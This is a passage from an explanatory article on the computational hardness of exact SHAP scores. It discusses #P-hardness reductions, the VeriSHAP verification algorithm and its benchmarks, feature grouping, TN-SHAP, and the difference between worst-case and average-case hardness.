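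When the weights are short, a table of sums is faster. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* uses the fast Fourier transform to compute the Shapley–Shubik indices of all n voters in time proportional to n × q × log q, where q is the quota. Splitting into halves is faster once the quota has more than about n/2 binary digits, which is 20 for 40 features.

Under #ETH, the exponent can shrink by a constant factor but must stay linear in the number of features. The standard reduction encodes a 3-CNF formula as a subset-sum problem. Each variable gets two numbers, one for each truth value, and a digit in the target forces the solution to contain exactly one of them. Each clause gets a decimal digit that counts its true literals, and two filler numbers that can add 1 and 2 to that digit. The target for the digit is 4, so there is exactly one way to choose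 the fillers if the clause has one, two or three true literals, and no way if it has none. The subset-sum solutions therefore match the satisfying assignments one to one. A formula with n variables and m clauses gives 2n + 2m numbers, so a 2^o(N) algorithm for linear threshold classifiers with N features would contradict the version of #ETH stated in terms of the number of clauses.

### How VeriSHAP works

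Neural networks in general don't have a single weighted sum that can be split in two, so Boetius, Bassan and colleagues try to settle many coalitions at once in *Verified SHAP*. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, uses techniques from neural network verification, which are used to prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs.

To compute the score of feature i, VeriSHAP divides the coalitions of the other features into branches. A branch is defined by some features that its coalitions must contain and some that they must not contain, with the rest left free. If s features are fixed in this way and r of them are included, the total Shapley weight of the branch is

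$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

For each branch, VeriSHAP finds a lower and an upper bound on the change in v when feature i joins any coalition in the branch. It multiplies these bounds by the weights and adds them up over all branches to get a range that must contain the score. If the range is too wide, VeriSHAP splits a branch into the coalitions that include some free feature and those that don't.

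In the running example, the changes for x1's score are 1/8 for the empty coalition, 1/4 for {x2}, and 0 for {x3} and {x2, x3}. Suppose the bounds are as tight as possible.

| Branches | Weights | Bounds on the change | Range for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/4 |
| With x3; without x3 | 1/2; 1/2 | 0; 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/16 to 1/8 |
| With x3; without x3 but with x2; without both | 1/2; 1/6; 1/3 | 0; 1/4; 1/8 | 1/12 |

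After the first split, the bounds for the branch with x3 meet at 0, so the algorithm doesn't need to evaluate that branch's two coalitions separately.

VeriSHAP computes the bounds by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. One example is the neuron ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with x1 = x2 = 1 as the input to explain and a baseline of zeros. If both features are free, the sum inside the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. In a branch that includes x1, the sum lies between −1 and 0, so the output is 0 for every coalition in that branch. With a background sample instead of a single baseline, VeriSHAP computes these bounds for each row and averages them.

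Plain ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore how neurons depend on the same features. VeriSHAP therefore uses CROWN-IBP, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions. For linear models, the first upper and lower bounds are already equal. A ReLU network is linear on any branch where each neuron is either always active or always inactive, so splitting can stop there. In the worst case, no branch can be settled early and the algorithm has to consider all 2^(n−1) coalitions.

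The implementation bounds v rather than changes in v, so it can use the same branches for every feature. It splits up to 4,096 branches at a time, choosing those that contribute most to the remaining gap.

### What VeriSHAP could compute

Boetius and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. They explained the first ten test inputs for each network with a background sample of 100 rows, on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 600 seconds. For comparison, they ran ExactSHAP, the optimised enumeration in the widely used shap library. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means that, for every feature, half the gap between the bounds was at most 10 percent of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

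| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| BreastCancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
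| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Enumeration was faster than VeriSHAP up to 2^20 coalitions but ran out of GPU memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact scores for up to 2^25 coalitions and bounds within 10 percent for 2^60.

The advantage for exact scores may be smaller than it looks in the table. Enumeration ran out of memory, but a version that processed coalitions in batches could have continued. If its time doubled with each feature, the 9 seconds for 20 features would become about five minutes for 25, close to VeriSHAP's 316 seconds. This estimate is rough because the networks differ in size. But for Sonar, enumeration at the same rate would take hundreds of thousands of years.

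The bounds for Sonar can be too wide to determine even the sign of a typical score. By the efficiency property, the 60 scores add up to the output minus the average output. If the average is close to 0, a typical score is about 1.7 percent of the output, much smaller than the uncertainty of 10 percent in either direction. In a separate test on one Sonar input, VeriSHAP narrowed the uncertainty to 1.13 percent in 400 seconds.

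VeriSHAP couldn't compute tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features: HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56) and Online News (58). The LungCancer network has two hidden layers of four neurons each, whereas the Sonar network has two layers of 32, so neither the number of features nor the number of neurons is a reliable guide to difficulty. The width of the first bounds is a better guide, and it lets users recognise a hard case early. Across the tabular networks, Boetius and colleagues found a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic scales, between this width and the number of branches needed to get within 10 percent.

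Boetius and colleagues tested the effect of network size by training networks with one to 32,768 hidden neurons on the Mushroom data. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. The number of splits hardly changed beyond two neurons, probably because most of the networks had learned similar decision boundaries. The activation function mattered more. Exact scores took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with the smooth tanh function, which is never exactly linear. The tanh network needed only 61 seconds to get within 0.1 percent, so most of the time went into removing the remaining uncertainty.

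Exact scores also let researchers measure the errors of sampling methods on larger problems than before. In these tests, the newer estimator LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, as earlier studies on fewer features had suggested. Another estimator, TreeMSR, did well on some networks and badly on others.

### Sixty-four superpixels in 34 seconds

VeriSHAP's largest exact result is for a convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The image shows a 2, and the output being explained is the network's score for the digit 4. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid of superpixels, blocks of neighbouring pixels that enter or leave a coalition together. Although 64 superpixels have more than 10^19 coalitions, VeriSHAP computed all 64 Shapley values exactly in 34 seconds. It used at most about two million splits, in 512 rounds of up to 4,096 each.

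This was possible because the value function was constant over many coalitions, and the algorithm detected this. In every branch that it closed, the bounds met before the branch shrank to a single coalition. The set-up probably helped, because missing superpixels took the value 0 instead of values from 100 background rows. If black pixels are also stored as 0, as is common for MNIST, a completely black superpixel looks the same whether or not it is in the coalition. With 30 such superpixels, for example, only 2^34 different images would remain. This result for one image does not show that 64 features are generally manageable.

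### Grouping features changes the question

The MNIST images have 784 pixels, and scoring each one would involve 2^784 coalitions. Grouping pixels reduces this number, but a group's score measures the effect of revealing all its members at once, which is generally not the sum of their individual scores.

In the running example, x1, x2 and x3 score 4/48, 22/48 and 4/48. If x1 and x2 form a group, only four coalitions remain, with values 3/8 (nothing revealed), 1 (the group), 1/2 (x3) and 1 (everything). The group then scores (1/2)(5/8) + (1/2)(1/2) = 27/48, slightly more than the sum of its members' separate scores, 26/48. Grouping can also change the scores of features outside the group. Here, the score of x3 falls from 4/48 to 3/48.

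Under a product distribution, the group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the model is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the group and one only on the other features. Even then, the members' scores can cancel. For the model x1 − x2 and the input (1,1), the individual scores are 1/2 and −1/2, but a group of both features scores 0. The scores also depend on how the features are grouped. For colour photographs and traffic signs, Boetius and colleagues used segments that follow the contents of the image instead of a regular grid.

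Some features form natural groups. If a table stores a person's occupation as ten 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1, it makes little sense to reveal the columns separately.

Grouping does not always remove the hardness. If all the features form one group, the only score is the prediction minus the average output. Computing this average under the uniform distribution is #P-hard for the networks discussed earlier. But with a fixed baseline or a background sample, computing a coalition's value takes only one run of the model per row. Sixteen groups and 100 rows then require about 6.6 million runs, however many features the groups contain.

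### Exact scores for a substitute model

Most other recent methods avoid the exponential search by restricting the model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), a paper on a causal variant of Shapley values, observes that exact computation is generally feasible only when the model has structure that an algorithm can exploit. Its examples include decision trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) adds a fast parallel method for product games, whose multiplicative structure can be read directly off the trained model.

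A model without such structure can be approximated by one that has it. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) introduces TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network to the original model, either everywhere or only near the input being explained, and then computes exact Shapley values for the tensor network. With n features, this second step takes a number of evaluations proportional to n instead of 2^n. Excluding the time for fitting, TN-SHAP took milliseconds per explanation on models trained on UCI data and was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at comparable accuracy.

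As *QuadraSHAP* points out, the values are exact for the fitted network, not for the original model. If the two models' outputs differ by at most δ on every input used in the calculation, each score is off by at most 2δ. A good fit on a sample of inputs does not establish a bound δ, because the models may differ on hybrid inputs outside the sample.

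## What do worst-case proofs say about trained networks?

A #P-hardness theorem for a class of networks means that no polynomial-time algorithm returns the exact SHAP scores for every network in the class and every input, unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Under that assumption, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or runs too long on some network, though different algorithms may fail on different networks.

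#P-hardness applies only to infinite families of networks, so it isn't defined for one trained network and one input. The scores in that case are a fixed list of numbers, and a program that prints the list is a fast and correct algorithm, although finding the list may take years.

The theorems also don't show how common the hard networks are. Suppose each model in an artificial class consists of a CNF formula and a password of n bits. If the password is all zeros, the model computes the formula, and otherwise it always outputs 0. Exact scores are #P-hard to compute for this class because it contains every CNF formula. But if we draw the password at random, all the scores are 0 except with probability 2^−n, which is about one in a billion for n = 30.

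Worst-case hardness means that some instances of a problem are hard. Average-case hardness is stronger and means that typical instances, drawn from a stated distribution, are hard too. All the SHAP theorems so far are about the worst case.

### Constructed networks and trained ones

The networks in the proofs have an unusual structure. Some encode a partition problem in weights with very many digits, and others have one hidden neuron for each clause of a formula.

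Trained networks may have properties that an algorithm can exploit. Some features may hardly affect the output, or the network may be close to linear over large regions of its input space. VeriSHAP uses such regions, and it had to explore comparatively few branches in the experiments reported in *Verified SHAP*.

Repeated weights also make exact computation faster. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, give an algorithm for the Banzhaf index that takes about k(n/k)^k steps for n voters with only k different weights. For 100 voters and four weights, that is about 1.6 million steps, however many digits the weights have. Grouping features by weight also works for the average output of a linear threshold classifier, because the weighted sum depends only on how many features of each weight are 1. With four weights and 25 features of each, there are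 26^4 (about 457,000) combinations of counts to consider instead of 2^100 inputs.

None of this proves that exact Shapley scores are easy to compute for trained networks. If we trained a network on data labelled by a CNF formula and it matched the formula on every input, we could compute the number of satisfying assignments from its exact scores.

### Why random permanents are as hard as any

Computing the permanent of a matrix is the best-known problem for which random instances are provably about as hard as the worst ones. Richard Lipton's 1991 proof, which grew out of his work on testing programs, relies on the fact that the permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in the entries, as *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) explains.

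The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. To find the permanent of an arbitrary matrix A, an algorithm could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a matrix R whose entries are uniformly random numbers from 0 to p − 1.
2. Ask a solver for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n + 1)R.
3. Find the polynomial of degree at most n in t that passes through these n + 1 values, and evaluate it at t = 0, where A + tR is A.

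Suppose p = 7, A has rows (1,2) and (3,4), and R has rows (1,3) and (5,2). The permanents of A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R are 3, 2 and 0 modulo 7. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at 0 is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third, which gives 9 − 6 + 0 = 3. Computed directly, the permanent of A is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which is also 3 modulo 7.

Each matrix in the second step is uniformly random on its own, even though A is not. So if a solver fails on at most one random matrix in 3n, the chance that it fails on any of the n + 1 queries is at most (n + 1)/(3n), or about a third for large n. Repeating the procedure with fresh random matrices and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error negligible. Doing this for several primes determines the permanent as an ordinary whole number.

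This technique is called random self-reduction. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) later proved that the problem remains #P-hard even if the solver succeeds on only a fraction α of n × n matrices, provided that the prime p exceeds (3n/α)². This fraction can shrink like one over a polynomial in n. For 100 × 100 matrices and a success rate of 1 percent, any prime above 900 million is large enough.

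Some hard problems probably have no such reduction. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) notes that NP-complete problems cannot have reductions that fix all their queries in advance unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

### What a similar theorem for SHAP would need

An average-case theorem for SHAP needs a distribution over models and a reduction that turns any model into random models from that distribution. For one family of models, both follow from a result in physics. In *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average*, Gamarnik and Kızıldağ (2018) study a sum over all 2^n settings of n variables that are each −1 or 1. Each setting contributes the exponential of a weighted sum of the variables and their pairwise products, with weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. They prove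 that if a polynomial-time algorithm computed this sum exactly with probability at least 1/n^k for some fixed k, every problem in #P would be easy. Before computing the sum, they round the exponential of each weight to a fixed number of binary digits so that an exact answer can be written down.

The physics paper is not about explanations, but the theorem has a consequence for SHAP. The sum is 2^n times the average output of a model that predicts the exponential of a weighted sum with pairwise terms, a form statisticians use to predict counts. By the efficiency property, the SHAP scores for an input add up to its prediction minus this average. The prediction is easy to compute, so the average, and hence the sum, can be computed from exact scores. For example, suppose a model with two features outputs 1/2 when they are equal and 2 when they differ. For the input (1,1), both scores are −3/8,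 so the average is 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4 and the sum is 4 × 5/4 = 5, which equals 1/2 + 1/2 + 2 + 2. Computing exact scores is therefore hard on average for this family with Gaussian weights.

The proof works because the exponential function turns sums into products, which makes the total a polynomial in the rounded factors. The counts for threshold functions do not follow a polynomial in this way. For example, the classifier x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 ≥ c accepts 8, 7, 6 and 5 inputs for c = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only polynomial in c of degree at most 3 that fits these values gives 4 at c = 4, but the correct count is 3. The kinks in ReLU networks cause a similar problem.

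The output of a tensor network, by contrast, is a polynomial in the entries of its tensors. *Contracting projected entangled pair states is average-case hard* (2018) proves that evaluating random two-dimensional tensor networks is average-case hard. This result doesn't extend to SHAP through Lemma 7, because even a single prediction of such a model can be hard to compute.

Trained networks pose a further difficulty because their distribution depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and has no known formula. The reduction adds random multiples of another weight matrix to a network's weights, which would generally turn a trained network into one that training would never produce.

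### What is known about random classifiers

No published theorem seems to establish average-case hardness of exact SHAP scores for neural networks. The closest results are about counting, sampling or averaging for random models, and they give mixed evidence on whether such hardness holds.

A polynomial-time algorithm can estimate how many inputs a single linear threshold classifier accepts for any weights, including random ones. The algorithm in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024) takes about n^1.5/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, for a relative error of ε.

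The closest evidence on exact answers concerns finding a subset with a given sum, not counting such subsets. *Dense Subset Sum may be the hardest* (2015) cites a proof that random instances are hardest when the target has about as many binary digits as there are numbers. For 100 features, the target would have about 100 binary digits, far more than the weights of a trained model usually have.

Handling many threshold tests at once can be harder than handling one. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024), in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, consider random weighted sums, proportional in number to the features, and ask for inputs that keep every sum within fixed limits. A small neural network could perform these tests. They prove that Boolean circuits of limited depth cannot draw such inputs almost uniformly, and neither can algorithms whose output changes little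 when the weights change little. They believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this sampling, but a proof would separate P from #P.

Approximately counting solutions is easier for random CNF formulas than for the worst ones. *Counting random k-SAT near the satisfiability threshold* (Chen, Lonkar and colleagues, 2024) studies formulas with k random literals per clause. These typically have solutions until there are about 2^k × ln 2 clauses per variable, or about 709 for k = 10. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the number of solutions to within any chosen percentage. It works for almost all formulas whose number of clauses per variable is at most 2^k divided by a fixed power of k. In the worst case, approximate counting already becomes intractable when variables appear in about 2^(k/2) clauses. The exponent of the algorithm's running time grows with k and the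 number of clauses per variable. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) seeks to remove this dependence for the related problem of sampling solutions.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of random ReLU networks without running them on any samples. The method starts from Gaussian inputs and tracks how each layer changes the means, covariances and higher-order measures of how the neurons vary together. At a width of 256, its best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with equal computation for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The proofs cover only untrained networks with random weights and polynomial activations, though the experiments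 used ReLU. The paper leaves trained networks as an open problem.

### Exact scores can be hard while estimates are good

Estimates can be accurate even when exact scores are #P-hard to compute. As explained earlier, the hardness proofs depend on digits far too small to matter in an explanation, and random sampling can estimate the scores of a model with bounded outputs to a few decimal places. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) describes power indices as intractable to compute but "easily approximable".

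Estimates can be poor for other reasons. If a model reacts to a rare event, most samples will miss it. Wu and colleagues point out that once an event's probability falls below 1/N, an estimate from N samples has a larger typical error than guessing zero. *Verified SHAP* also warns that estimators can be inaccurate when a model is highly nonlinear or its features interact strongly. Those problems depend on the model and the estimator, so they can't be predicted from a #P-hardness theorem for the whole class.

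### A larger network can be easier to explain

The class of networks with at most 1,000 neurons contains the class with at most 10, so computing SHAP scores for the larger class is at least as hard. The comparison does not extend to individual networks. For example, duplicating every neuron in the last hidden layer and halving the outgoing weights of each copy gives a larger network with the same outputs, and therefore the same SHAP scores.

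A single neuron with long weights belongs to a #P-hard class, but a large network can have tractable scores if its first hidden layer is narrow and has short weights. Extra width can even make estimates more accurate. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on random networks, the mean squared error of the basic method fell in proportion to 1/n^K for large widths n, where K is the highest order of the quantities it tracks. For K = 2, doubling the width from 128 to 256 therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, although each estimate also takes more computation.

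### An exact explanation can still mislead

Exact Shapley scores are easy to compute for decision trees, but that doesn't make them better explanations. Consider a tree that outputs 1 if x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it outputs 4 when x2 is 0 and 0 when x2 is 1. For the input (1,1), the tree outputs 1 without reading x2. Yet if the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, x1 gets a Shapley score of 0 and x2 gets −1/2.

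Under the uniform distribution, the average output is 3/2. Revealing x1 first lowers the expected output by 1/2, but revealing it after x2 raises it by 1/2, so the score of x1 is 0. Revealing x2 first lowers the expected output from 3/2 to 1/2, and revealing it second changes nothing, so the score of x2 is −1/2. These scores are the exact average changes in the expected output, but they give no credit to x1, the only feature the tree used, and may not be what the user wanted to know.

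Stability does not guarantee quality either. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of reliability metrics called the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after small changes to the input, the features or the model. An explainer that always returns the same scores has Δ = 0 and gets a perfect index of 1, although it reveals nothing about any prediction. In their test of stability over time, a method that multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it had a Δ of 3.87 and an index of about 0.21, yet its explanations were far more informative.

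### How papers cite the hardness results

Some papers describe the hardness more precisely than others. *Verified SHAP* cites the #P-hardness theorem and adds that it doesn't settle whether scores can sometimes be computed efficiently in practice. Its abstract, however, attributes the intractability to the exponential number of feature subsets, and that number alone doesn't make the problem hard, as linear regression shows. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues call SHAP "NP-hard" for neural networks, which is correct but weaker than the known #P-hardness. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), which assigns Shapley values to training examples, states that its problem is #P-hard "when the weights are written in binary", which is an important condition.

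In a new hardness result, Sengupta and colleagues state that computing ERI-R exactly from exact Shapley values is #P-hard "in the worst case". ERI-R is the member of their family of measures that tracks how much an explanation changes when two redundant features are merged. For the proof, they choose a distance that compares the scores of only one feature and set that feature's score after the merger to 0, so the distance equals the absolute value of the original score. They then find the score's sign with a second query, on a model that raises the score by a known amount.

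This proof doesn't fit the definition in the paper's main text, which drops the removed feature from both explanations before comparing them. This leaves that feature's score out of the distance, so the theorem covers only the appendix's version of the metric.

The proof also cites Deng and Papadimitriou for the claim that Shapley values are #P-hard to compute when an algorithm can only query the value of each coalition, but their theorem is about voting games described by their weights. With queries alone, a stronger result holds without any complexity assumption. Each score depends on the value of every coalition, so an algorithm that skips even one cannot be right for all games. #P-hardness is relevant to neural networks because an algorithm can also read their weights. Sengupta and colleagues add that the computation ERI-R needs depends on the chosen SHAP approximation, because SHAP software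 almost always uses one.

### Exact answers, tokens and pixels

Requiring an exact value can cause difficulties unrelated to counting. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* proves that, when squared error measures the quality of predictions, an exact value can have exponentially many binary digits. No algorithm could write out such a value in polynomial time, but a user needs only the first few digits.

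Most of the hardness proofs assume independent binary features, but the hardness remains when features can take more values. A token in a language model can be one of tens of thousands of symbols, and a pixel often has 256 brightness levels. If missing tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a model can treat half of the vocabulary as 0 and the other half as 1. Each token then acts as a uniform binary feature, so the earlier proofs apply. The same works for pixels if the model treats levels 0 to 127 as 0 and the rest as 1.

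If the software instead replaces every missing token with the same mask symbol, each position holds either the original token or the mask, so it is effectively a binary feature. Computing the scores is then a case of baseline SHAP, and the proofs from voting games apply. The same is true for images when the software replaces missing pixels with black.

Independence is a less realistic assumption. Tokens drawn independently rarely form a sentence, and pixels drawn that way look like noise, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Conditioning on the visible features avoids such inputs but changes the scores. Suppose two neighbouring binary pixels are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model outputs the first. For an image in which both are 1, pasting values into random images gives the first pixel a score of 1/2 and the second a score of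 0. Conditioning gives each a score of 1/4, because either pixel determines the other. For realistic images, conditioning also requires a model of how the pixels depend on one another. The earlier result for naive Bayes distributions shows that this dependence alone can make the scores hard to compute.
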